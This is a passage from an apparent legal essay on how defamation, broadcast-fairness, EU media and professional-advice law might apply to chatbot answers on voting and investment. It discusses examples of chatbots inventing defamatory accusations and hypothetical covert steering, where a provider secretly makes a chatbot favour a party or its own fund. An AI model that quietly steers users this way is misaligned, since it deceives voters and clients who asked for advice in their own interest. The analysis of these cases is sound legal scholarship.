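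Listeners' rights protect the voter against a ban such as Brazil's better than they protect the provider. She asked for a recommendation, and the state forbade anyone to give her one. But she asked which party fits her wishes, and she has no interest in a disguised advertisement for another. Requiring the provider to disclose a deliberate preference for Party A would give her more information. The Supreme Court also relied on the audience's interests in *Red Lion*, where they supported the regulation.

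### What American publishers pay for their freedom

A publisher is responsible for what it chooses to print. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues that American courts should hold companies accountable for the harm their chatbots do. So far, these companies have faced only minor consequences in the United States.

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it wrote that the plaintiff was accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the case. He sued OpenAI, apparently the first defamation claim over a chatbot's output, and a Georgia state court ruled against him in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that he hadn't shown the journalist believed the accusation. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI,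 finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) adds that, in the judge's view, ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist about errors.

American law also makes public figures prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the opinion as implying that a provider that takes steps to prevent invented facts can't have acted with actual malice. If other judges agree, almost any large provider could defeat a politician's suit. Walters was an unusually weak plaintiff, though, because the only known reader of the accusation didn't believe it.

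Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a stronger claim. He says that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, falsely accused him of sexual assault and gave arguments for executing him. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss his suit. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams applied ordinary defamation law and left the new questions for later. Starbuck also alleges that Google built a bias against him into the model, and his evidence is the chatbot's own output. Adams thought it too early to rule out that the system can review its own programming. But chatbots can make false claims about their own design, just as they can about people, so Starbuck will probably need Google's internal documents to prove the bias.

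Publishers owe even less to readers who act on bad information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. A federal appeals court held that Putnam, which had distributed the book, was not liable. The judges found that product liability covers physical things, not the ideas in a book, and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. They distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as they use a compass.

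Suppose the patient with prostate cancer asks a chatbot how much of a drug to take and gets a dangerous figure. If a judge treats the answer like the mushroom book, the patient will probably lose. His lawyer would point out that Putnam neither wrote nor edited the book, while the provider built the system that composed the answer. That argument becomes stronger the more firmly the provider insists that the words are its own expression. In the Garcia case, Conway allowed product liability claims about defects in the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

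A provider that calls an answer its own speech may also lose the protection of Section 230, a 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for information that others supply. In 2024 a federal appeals court let a mother sue TikTok after its algorithm recommended a video of a choking challenge to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The judges reasoned that under *Moody* the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect.

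Navaroli writes that no American court had given definitive guidance by July 2026 on how the First Amendment applies to AI output. The next test may be a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow is contesting OpenAI's free speech defence.

### Germany's courts charge more and protect less

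German judges have been much more willing to hold providers responsible. In August 2025 Grok replied to a user on X with a list of institutions that depend heavily on state money. The list included Campact, a German campaigning organisation, which denied receiving any. In September the LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court, ordered xAI not to repeat the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Because the claim damaged Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true, and it offered no evidence. The court held xAI responsible even though AI had written the post. xAI had adopted Grok's statements by presenting them on its account, and users would find them more believable because Grok described them as based on facts. The order was provisional and xAI barely contested the facts, so the reasoning is brief.

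A regional court in Munich went into much more detail on 28 May 2026. When people searched for a German publishing house, Google suggested adding the word "scam". Its AI Overview then said that the firm was known for dubious practices and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. The court held Google liable for the overview as its own statement, because the software had used its own words and structure and had connected the publisher with the companies behind the scams, which none of the linked pages did (LG München I, 2026).

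German law normally doesn't hold search engines liable until someone notifies them of an obvious violation, since the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich judges thought this reason didn't apply to AI summaries, because people can find websites without them. Google argued that users know they should check the summaries. The judges compared those users to people who read only a newspaper's front page, and a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. In the Georgia case, by contrast, OpenAI's warnings had helped it win.

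Other German courts have reached similar conclusions, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), but the matter isn't settled. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google plans to appeal, and an appeal from a court in Hamm can take the issue to Germany's highest civil court. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case about AI Overviews that recommended cheap imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that each statement there linked to a supporting search result, so users would see the overviews as a search format and not as Google's own advertising. A recommendation based on the voter's three wishes goes beyond any source, so it resembles the Munich overview more than the Berlin one.

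The Munich judges also considered whether Google could defend the summary as an opinion. They accepted that Google has freedom of expression under the German constitution, but gave it less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and didn't express anyone's conviction, and because offering AI search was mainly a business activity. A German provider may therefore be liable as an author but have weaker protection for its speech than an author would. This can be justified, though it looks unfair to providers, because the injured publisher suffers the same damage whoever wrote the sentence, and the case for tolerating harsh opinions depends partly on someone holding them.

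Party B could use these rulings if a chatbot falsely told the voter that the party planned to close nurseries, but not if the chatbot only recommended Party A, because that recommendation contains no false statement about Party B.

### Editorial responsibility in EU law

EU legislation explicitly protects editors, but it ties the protection to human control. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, forbids governments to interfere in the editorial decisions of media services. The act defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organisation of programmes or press publications that a service offers to the public. OpenAI controls how ChatGPT behaves in general, but nobody there selects the answer the voter gets, and a private answer to one person is neither a programme nor a press publication.

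Article 50 of the AI Act supports the same conclusion. Since August 2026, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has had to disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. EU lawmakers evidently did not think that running an AI system amounts to editing, since the exception would otherwise cover every provider.

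OpenAI would therefore have a weak claim to the exemption for editorial opinions in the EU regulation on political advertising if its managers secretly instructed ChatGPT to favour Party A. Its claim would be stronger if the managers published a signed endorsement on its website and ChatGPT quoted it. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights would still protect the company, because it covers everyone and not only the press. But a state could restrict the hidden instruction if it showed that this was necessary to protect voters.

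### An endorsement from a chatbot

In the United States, a provider could probably endorse a party through its chatbot legally. Suppose the voter lists her three wishes and ChatGPT answers, "OpenAI supports Party A in this election, for these reasons." The company has chosen a party and given a political opinion in its own name, and the First Amendment protects political opinions more strongly than almost any other speech.

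Many people who accept endorsements from newspapers would still object to this answer. Some of their reasons apply to newspapers too. Newspapers are also large companies whose owners have political interests, and in 1974 many American cities had just one newspaper. A chatbot may persuade people more effectively, but the law doesn't give columnists fewer rights for being persuasive.

Privacy is a better reason to treat a chatbot's endorsement differently from a newspaper's. A newspaper prints the same endorsement for everyone, so the opposing party can read it and reply. A chatbot can give each voter a different argument in a private conversation, so the opposing party would not know which arguments to answer.

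Readers also know that an editorial is opinion, and they can allow for the newspaper's political leaning. The economists Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight found in 2011 that newspaper endorsements influenced American voters, but that an endorsement of a Democrat had less influence when it came from a left-leaning paper. Chatbot users are less likely to allow for bias, since most respondents to the British survey of spring 2026 saw AI-generated political information as neutral.

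The most important difference is what the voter asked for. An editorial tells her which party the newspaper prefers, whereas she asked the chatbot which party suits her. Suppose a newspaper publishes a quiz called "Find your party" and secretly sets it to return Party A for most readers. They would be as angry with the newspaper as with a chatbot that did the same. And if ChatGPT told the voter that OpenAI supports Party A but that Party B is closer to her three wishes, few people would feel cheated. People accept an open endorsement from either source but resent a rigged match, so they are not holding chatbots to a stricter standard than newspapers.

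*Tornillo* doesn't settle whether the government may punish the rigged match. Editorial discretion protects unfair coverage, and a judge who followed the case strictly might protect an unfair quiz too. But the *Herald*'s readers knew they were reading the newspaper's opinion of Pat Tornillo. A provider that promises a voter her best match and delivers its own favourite has misdescribed its service, and the Federal Trade Commission's proposal on steered answers treats that kind of conduct as deception.

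## Broadcast fairness: a duty to present opposing sides

Between 1949 and 1987, a fairness rule required American broadcasters to cover public controversies and give opposing sides a hearing. A radio station that endorsed Party A and ignored Party B risked its licence, though a newspaper may do this freely. Japan and much of Europe still have rules of this kind. A similar rule for chatbots would stop a provider from quietly promoting Party A. Lawmakers would need new reasons for it, because those that courts accepted for broadcasting apply poorly to chatbots. They would also have to decide what counts as balance in a conversation with one voter.

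### The American fairness doctrine

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, set out the fairness doctrine in a 1949 report. The U.S. Supreme Court later described it as a "twofold duty": stations had to cover public issues adequately, and that coverage had to reflect opposing views accurately. The duty went well beyond elections. Ruane (2011) gives the construction of a nuclear plant and workers' rights as examples in *Fairness Doctrine*, a report for Congress. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Fairness Doctrine*, stations later had to look for issues that mattered to their communities, and from 1971 they had to report on their efforts.

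Stations could broadcast a one-sided programme if they gave the other side a reasonable hearing later. They did not have to give each side equal airtime, and they chose the speakers. In 1967 the FCC applied the doctrine to cigarette advertisements, so stations that ran them also had to broadcast warnings about smoking.

The FCC added two stricter rules that year. A station that broadcast an attack on someone's honesty or character while discussing a controversial issue had a week to tell that person and offer time for a reply. A station that endorsed a candidate had 24 hours to tell the rivals and offer them time to respond. If the endorsement rule covered chatbots and ChatGPT told users that OpenAI supported Party A, OpenAI would have to show Party B's reply to the same users. OpenAI could target the reply more precisely than any radio station because it knows who received the endorsement.

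### Red Lion and the scarcity of frequencies

In November 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a 15-minute talk in which the Reverend Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC sided with Cook. The station challenged the decision, and in 1969 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC*.

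The justices reasoned that far more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, and that stations sharing a frequency drown each other out. The government therefore has to give a frequency to one applicant and refuse the others. It may require the winner to broadcast views other than his own, since the applicants it refused have no station. The justices put the audience's interest in hearing those views above the broadcaster's interest in excluding them.

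Broadcasters argued that they would avoid controversy if every opinion they aired obliged them to give away airtime for replies. In *Red Lion*, the U.S. Supreme Court called this danger "at best speculative" and said that the FCC could act against stations that stopped covering controversial issues. It also found no proof that frequencies were no longer scarce. Five years later, in *Tornillo*, the justices rejected a similar right of reply against newspapers and did not mention *Red Lion*.

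### Did the doctrine silence stations?

The FCC eventually accepted the broadcasters' argument. In its 1985 report, it recalled that it had treated the holder of a scarce licence as a "public fiduciary", obliged to present diverse views. It now thought that audiences had plenty of other sources and that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversy. Broadcasters had described more than sixty cases in which they dropped or avoided a subject. But most of these broadcasters wanted the rule gone, and they could easily have blamed it for programmes they would not have made anyway.

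Congress voted in 1987 to make the fairness doctrine law, but President Ronald Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC abandoned the doctrine that August. Shu (2009), in *Fairness Doctrine*, a paper for the Federalist Society, says that Congress had already made it law in 1959, but a federal appeals court had decided in 1986 that Congress had only acknowledged the doctrine. The rules on personal attacks and endorsements lasted until 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine*, members of Congress later introduced bills to restore the doctrine and bills to stop the FCC from restoring it, and none passed.

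The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found in 1997 that the share of AM stations with news, talk and other informational formats had risen from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. The timing supports the FCC, but other changes also encouraged talk radio. Music listeners were moving to FM, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and satellites let one talk-show host reach hundreds of stations cheaply. Much of the new talk was conservative and made little room for opposing views, so listeners heard more controversy but less balance within each station.

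There is also some evidence that politicians used the doctrine to intimidate hostile broadcasters. In *Back to Muzak?*, a Heritage Foundation paper attacking the doctrine, Gattuso (2007) quotes Bill Ruder, a Democratic campaign consultant, describing a strategy to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" with complaints until they gave up. He also quotes a threat that the *Washington Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems" over its Watergate reporting, because the company owned television stations. Two quotations aren't enough to establish how often such pressure worked, but a station had to bear the costs Ruder had in mind even if it won.

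If regulators required only balance, a chatbot could comply most easily by declining every voting question, as the Dutch data protection authority wants. The American doctrine would not have allowed this, because it also required stations to cover the issues. A rule that copied it in full would require ChatGPT to help voters compare parties.

### The equal-time rule

American broadcasters still have a narrower duty under Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934. Covington's *FCC Issues Guidance Focused on Candidate Appearances on Talk Shows* (2026) explains that a station which gives one legally qualified candidate free airtime usually has to offer comparable time to the others running for the same office. Congress exempted genuine news interviews and some other news programmes. Officials applying the rule mostly count appearances, so they don't need to decide whether a discussion was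 fair.

The equal-time rule has still discouraged useful programmes. Congress suspended it in 1960 so that John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon could debate on television without every minor candidate. The next three elections had no televised debates between the main presidential candidates, partly because the leading candidates saw no advantage in them. The debates resumed in 1976, after the FCC had relaxed its reading of the rule.

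The equal-time rule has become a political issue again under Brendan Carr, whom Donald Trump made FCC chairman in January 2025. That month the FCC revived a complaint, dismissed a week earlier, about Kamala Harris's appearance on *Saturday Night Live* just before the 2024 election. The Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions* treats that appearance as the last time the rule took effect. NBC gave Trump free airtime afterwards.

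On 21 January 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau told broadcasters that a 2006 exemption of Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* interviews from the equal opportunities rule did not cover similar programmes. A programme "motivated by partisan purposes" would not qualify, according to *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *FCC Cracks Down on Talk Shows Hosting Partisan Candidates* (2026) described the notice as an effort to balance television that officials saw as highly partisan. In February, after CBS lawyers raised the rule, Stephen Colbert's show kept an interview with James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, off the air and put it on YouTube, where the rule does not apply. In May the FCC asked for public comment on whether ABC's *The View* is a genuine news interview programme, according to *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABC's The View Qualifies*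 (2026).

The think tank TechFreedom (2026) objects that the FCC is giving up its deference to editors' good-faith news judgments, after saying in 2003 that programmes need not ask for a ruling before interviewing candidates. TechFreedom adds that the notice encourages television shows, but not radio talk shows, to seek a ruling. This matters because conservatives dominate talk radio. Suhr, in *The FCC's Public Notice on “Bona Fide News”*, acknowledges that critics think the FCC's reading conflicts with the statute, precedent and the First Amendment.

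Section 315 would not cover the voter's chatbot even if the FCC could regulate it, because a candidate does not appear when ChatGPT describes her. But the dispute over *The View* shows how much a fairness rule depends on who applies it, since officials may have a sound legal argument and still choose their targets for political reasons.

### Japan's Article 4

Article 4 of Japan's Broadcast Act requires broadcasters to be politically fair, to report without distorting the facts and to present contested issues from as many angles as possible. It also prohibits them from harming public safety or good morals.

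Lawyers disagree about whether Article 4 of Japan's Broadcast Act is legally binding. Many constitutional scholars see it as an ethical standard that broadcasters apply to themselves. They point out that the act aims to secure free expression and protects programmes from outside interference, and that a minister who punished unfairness would be judging political speech. The communications ministry treats the article as binding, and the Radio Act lets the minister stop a station's transmissions for up to three months if the station breaks the Broadcast Act. In many democracies an independent regulator would make this decision, but in Japan a cabinet minister does.

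In 2015 Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that in extreme cases a single programme could breach the duty of political fairness. The ministry had traditionally looked at a station's output as a whole. In February 2016 she told parliament that she could not rule out ordering a station off the air if it kept ignoring the ministry's requests to comply. In March 2023 the opposition lawmaker Hiroyuki Konishi released internal documents in which an aide to Prime Minister Shinzo Abe pressed ministry officials to adopt the single-programme view. The ministry confirmed that the documents were its own. Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, said that the passages about her were fabricated, and the ministry could not establish whether they were accurate.

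No minister has ever taken a station off the air for breaching Article 4. Day-to-day supervision comes mostly from the Broadcasting Ethics and Program Improvement Organization, which the public broadcaster NHK and the commercial stations set up in 2003. It investigates programmes and publishes opinions that its members promise to respect. In 2017 its ethics committee wrote that election coverage needs to be fair in quality, not quantity, so stations need not give every candidate equal time. That standard would suit chatbots better than an equal-time rule, but the people applying it would need editorial experience and access to the chatbots' answers.

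Article 4 does not cover chatbots. The act defines broadcasting as transmission that the public is meant to receive directly, and the chatbot's answer goes only to the voter who asked.

### Moldova's balance rule

The European Court of Human Rights has accepted a strict fairness rule in Moldovan law, which required each channel's news to be politically balanced. In 2012 Moldova's broadcasting regulator withdrew the licence of the television channel NIT, which had kept breaking the rule after a series of milder penalties. The channel had supported the communist opposition party and harshly criticised the government and its coalition (Voorhoof, 2022, *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova*).

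In *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found by fourteen votes to three that Moldova had not violated the channel NIT's freedom of expression. The court distinguished internal pluralism, a variety of views within one outlet, from external pluralism, a variety of outlets. Law and Pluralism's *NIT S.r.l. c. Repubblica di Moldavia* summarises the court as saying that one can make up for a lack of the other. Countries therefore have considerable freedom to choose between requiring balance from every channel and licensing channels with different leanings.

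The judges limited the precedent. Media Azi, a Moldovan media site, quotes their remark that the rule "might be seen as rather strict" but dated from before digital television, when national frequencies were very limited. Three judges of the European Court of Human Rights jointly dissented, complaining that the majority had still paid too little attention to how broadcasting had changed. They also wanted a station to have a prompt court hearing, with a chance to stay on the air meanwhile, unless it posed a serious and imminent threat to the state. Their concern is understandable, because a regulator had closed a channel that attacked the government.

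### Do the reasons for these rules fit chatbots?

Lawmakers have justified fairness rules by the scarcity of channels, the public licence and broadcasting's influence on a mass audience.

Chatbots are not scarce in the way broadcast frequencies were in *Red Lion*. One company's chatbot doesn't interfere with another's, and a user can open a second one in seconds. In 1997 the US Supreme Court refused to extend the scarcity argument to the internet for much the same reason. A few companies run the most popular chatbots, but in *Tornillo* the Court did not accept concentration as a justification for regulating newspapers.

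Being able to switch helps users only if the alternatives differ and users know it. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a test in which the design studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. They agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

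If these leanings reach the public, Americans already have external pluralism of a sort. But television viewers usually know which channels lean left or right, while many people assume chatbots are neutral. In Japan the competing models leaned towards the same party, so a voter who switched would often have got the same recommendation. The argument for requiring balance within each chatbot is therefore stronger there than the number of chatbots would suggest.

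Chatbot providers also have no public licence. A broadcaster accepts duties in return for a frequency that the government denies to others, whereas OpenAI needs no permission to answer questions. A government could require a licence, but it would then have to justify restricting who may run a chatbot. The histories of Moldova, Japan and the FCC are a reason to hesitate, since licensing gives officials a way to pressure companies whose answers they dislike.

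Influence is a more promising justification. The European Court has long held that television affects people more immediately and powerfully than print, and chatbots can be persuasive too. But few people ask them for voting recommendations. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of the US conversations, or at most about 25. That share probably rose later, since Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, though most of those users wanted information.

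People were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about either, and news coverage is thin, so a bad answer is less likely to be corrected. A duty to be careful in these contests would be easier to defend than a general duty based on chatbots' total audience.

Such a duty would also be hard to enforce. The FCC relied heavily on complaints from people who had heard a broadcast, but only the voter sees the chatbot's answer to her, and she can't tell from it whether other people heard about Party B. A regulator would have to test the chatbot or examine a large sample of its real answers.

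### Three kinds of balance for one voter

Balance could mean equal space for each party within an answer, equal treatment of people with opposite views, or equal results across all users. In the earlier invented example, the voter matched Party A at 62% and Party B at 61%. Her mirror image is a voter who considers the same issues equally important but takes the opposite position on each. On the same scale from 1 to 11, his scores come out like this:

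| Issue | Importance | Opposite voter | Party A | Party B | Weighted gap, A | Weighted gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the consumption tax | 5 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 5 × 8 = 40 | 5 × 0 = 0 |
| Spend more on childcare | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 7 = 21 |
| Tighten immigration | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Total | 10 | | | | 48 | 23 |

The worst possible total is again 100, so he matches Party B at 77% and Party A at 52%. That gap is wider than hers, as she is almost tied between the parties.

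Equal space would give both voters a paragraph on Party A and an equally long one on Party B. This helps her see that she has two good options, but it misleads him if the layout suggests that his options are equally good. Equal space also becomes unwieldy with more parties. At 80 words each, the eleven parties in the Japanese test would take 880 words, many of them about parties that oppose everything the voter asked for.

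Equal treatment would let the chatbot name one party to each of them, with three reasons and the same degree of confidence. He would get good advice, but she would never hear that Party B was one point behind. Being more hesitant with her than with him would be accurate, but someone comparing the two answers for equal conviction might mistake the difference for bias. The chatbot could also pass that comparison by refusing to help either of them.

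Equal results would require the chatbot to recommend each party equally often. Suppose 2,000 users share her views and 10,000 share his. Matching each user to the closest party gives Party A 2,000 recommendations and Party B 10,000. To give each party 6,000, the chatbot would have to recommend Party A, a 52% match, to 4,000 people who match Party B at 77%. It would also have to give different answers to people with identical views.

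A regulator could choose a less crude target than equal numbers, but the choice is political. In the German test, Gemini recommended the AfD more often than the proximity formula did, and about twice as often as people had voted for it. Aiming for the party's vote share would protect the existing distribution of votes, while aiming for the formula's share would rely on the issues chosen for the formula.

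Equal results could also mean that the same question gets the same answer whoever asks it. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested this at Princeton just before the midterms by having 160 American ChatGPT users ask identical questions in their own accounts, with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The effect is small, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. Still, the slant came from what the answers emphasised, so a user would hardly notice it. The voter may want ChatGPT to remember that she cares about childcare without having asked it to guess her party.

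### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure balance

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another AI model grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. An answer counts as biased if it dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, presents political opinions as the tested model's own, covers one side selectively or refuses without good reason.

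On OpenAI's test for political bias, the worst scores for its older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models of October 2025 scored about 30% lower. Strongly charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also applied the test to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers, a total that includes answers about recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. At the 2.5 billion prompts a day that OpenAI reported in mid-2025, that would still allow up to 250,000 biased answers daily.

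OpenAI's test is closest to equal space because its grader checks whether an answer covers several legitimate views, though it doesn't count words. The test makes an exception when the user asks for one side. It is unclear whether a voter who asks for her best match has asked for one side, so the test does not determine how ChatGPT should answer her.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested whether models treat opposing political views equally. It gave them 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one for an argument in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and one in favour of Republican policy. A Claude model compared the two answers in each pair for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, against 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama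 4.

The researchers separately measured how often answers acknowledged the opposing view and how often models refused. Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness but mentioned opposing views in only 46% of answers, so equal treatment doesn't guarantee balance within an answer. OpenAI's GPT-5, used as an alternative grader, agreed with the Claude grader on 92% of individual judgments. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user asked.

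Anthropic's latest even-handedness score is 99%, for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site found no count of pairs, grader or margin of error published with the score. It ran its own 36 pairs of mirrored prompts through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a grader from another company judged 34 to 36 of them even-handed. The test is too small to distinguish 94% from 99%, but it suggests that Anthropic's result doesn't come only from having Claude grade Claude.

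Anthropic and OpenAI both concentrated on American politics and on single answers, and OpenAI left out web search. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. Searching makes outdated answers less likely, but these percentages don't show which sources the models found.

Neither test asks a model to choose among several parties. A chatbot could recommend the Communists to every voter who wants to keep Article 9 of Japan's constitution and the Liberal Democrats to every voter who wants to amend it, with equally thorough reasons. It would score perfectly on a test of mirrored requests but never recommend the Social Democrats, who match the first group just as well.

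## Professional advice: licence, care and loyalty

A patient with early prostate cancer wants to know which treatment suits him, from a doctor who understands the disease, has read his test results and earns nothing extra by sending him to surgery. A court that applied the law of professional advice to a chatbot would therefore ask whether the answer was good for the person who asked. Judges in the search, newspaper and broadcasting cases had no reason to ask that. Under a fairness rule, for example, a broadcaster owes its audience both sides of an argument.

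### What makes advice professional

A professional adviser claims expertise that her client lacks and applies it to his situation. He relies on her because he can't check her work. If she is a doctor or a lawyer, she normally needs a licence, which a public or professional body grants after examining her and can withdraw. She owes her client a duty of care, and judges hold her to the standard of care, which is what a competent member of her profession would have done. She also owes him a duty of loyalty, so she must put his interests first and tell him about conflicts of interest, and she must keep his secrets.

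A chatbot that answers the patient applies medical knowledge to the details he typed, and he may well rely on its answer. But it has no licence that a regulator could revoke, and what he tells it has less legal protection. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer.

A licence and a fiduciary duty often go together, as they do for lawyers, but either can exist without the other. An aunt who is trustee of an orphan's inheritance is a fiduciary, legally bound to act in the child's interest, but she needs no licence. An electrician needs a licence in many places but may recommend the fuse box that earns him the most. Licensing keeps unqualified people out before they harm anyone, whereas a court usually enforces loyalty after a client complains. A legislature could impose loyalty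 on chatbot providers without licensing them, which is roughly what supporters of "information fiduciaries" propose for companies that hold people's data.

### Newsletters and hotlines

Christopher Lowe ran an American investment advice firm until 1981, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked its registration. Courts had convicted him of misappropriating a client's funds, tampering with evidence and stealing from a bank. He went on publishing a newsletter that told between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers which stocks to buy, sell or hold, and he advertised a telephone hotline. The SEC sued to stop him.

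In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), all eight participating Supreme Court justices sided with Lowe. Five held that the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns". Lowe's subscribers all got the same text, so he came under the act's exception for genuine publications. The five thought fraud and overreaching were much less of a danger in publications sold openly than in personal dealings.

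Justice Byron White and two colleagues thought that the act did cover newsletters but that the First Amendment prevented the SEC from silencing Lowe. Under the test White proposed, someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercises judgment in light of the client's circumstances is practising a profession rather than publishing, and the government may require a licence. Without that personal connection, a licensing requirement is a restriction on speech. White wrote that Congress could not declare editorial writers fiduciaries for their readers and forbid unqualified ones to publish.

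A chatbot is much more like Lowe's hotline than his newsletter. The trial judge had barred him from advising subscribers by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and Lowe did not contest that part of the order. When the man of fifty tells a chatbot his age, savings and debts and it recommends a fund, the provider can hardly argue that it gives everyone the same text.

The provider still has other defences. The act applies to people in the business of advising on securities for compensation, and OpenAI would say that it sells a general assistant. It could also point out that White wrote of a speaker "directly acquainted" with the client's circumstances, and that nobody at OpenAI knows the saver. This second defence is weak, because it would exempt any firm from the licensing rules once it replaced its advisers with software.

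### Undisclosed interests

The Supreme Court had already decided what loyalty requires of an investment adviser. Capital Gains Research Bureau mailed a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. Six times in 1960, the firm bought shares in a company, recommended them to subscribers as a long-term investment, and sold its own shares at a profit when the price rose a few days later. The SEC asked for an order requiring the firm to tell subscribers about such trades. The lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to injure anyone or that any subscriber had lost money.

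In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the SEC did not have to prove that an adviser intended to harm clients or had actually harmed them. The justices read the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as treating advisers as fiduciaries and as aiming "to eliminate, or at least to expose, all conflicts of interest". An adviser who profits when his clients buy a share may recommend it for that reason without realising, so his sincerity is no defence. Subscribers must be able to judge for themselves whether he is serving "two masters".

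This rule would make an investigator's work much easier than a ban on self-preferencing does. To show that a chatbot favoured its provider's own fund, she had to ask the same question hundreds of times and compare the answers. Under the *Capital Gains* rule, she needs only the company register and one answer that names the fund without mentioning who owns it. The provider could not defend itself by arguing that the fund was good.

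White complained in *Lowe* that his colleagues had in effect overruled *Capital Gains*, because the firm in that case also published an impersonal report and might now escape the act. An AI provider would therefore have a strong reason to call itself a publisher, and the best argument against that claim is that its answers are personal.

### What a state may forbid a professional to say

A licence gives the state some control over the professional who holds it, and American courts have recently narrowed that control. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court found by five votes to four that California probably violated the First Amendment by making licensed clinics opposed to abortion post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The majority declined to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection. States may still require factual, uncontroversial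 disclosures in commercial speech, and may regulate conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech, such as requiring surgeons to explain the risks before operating.

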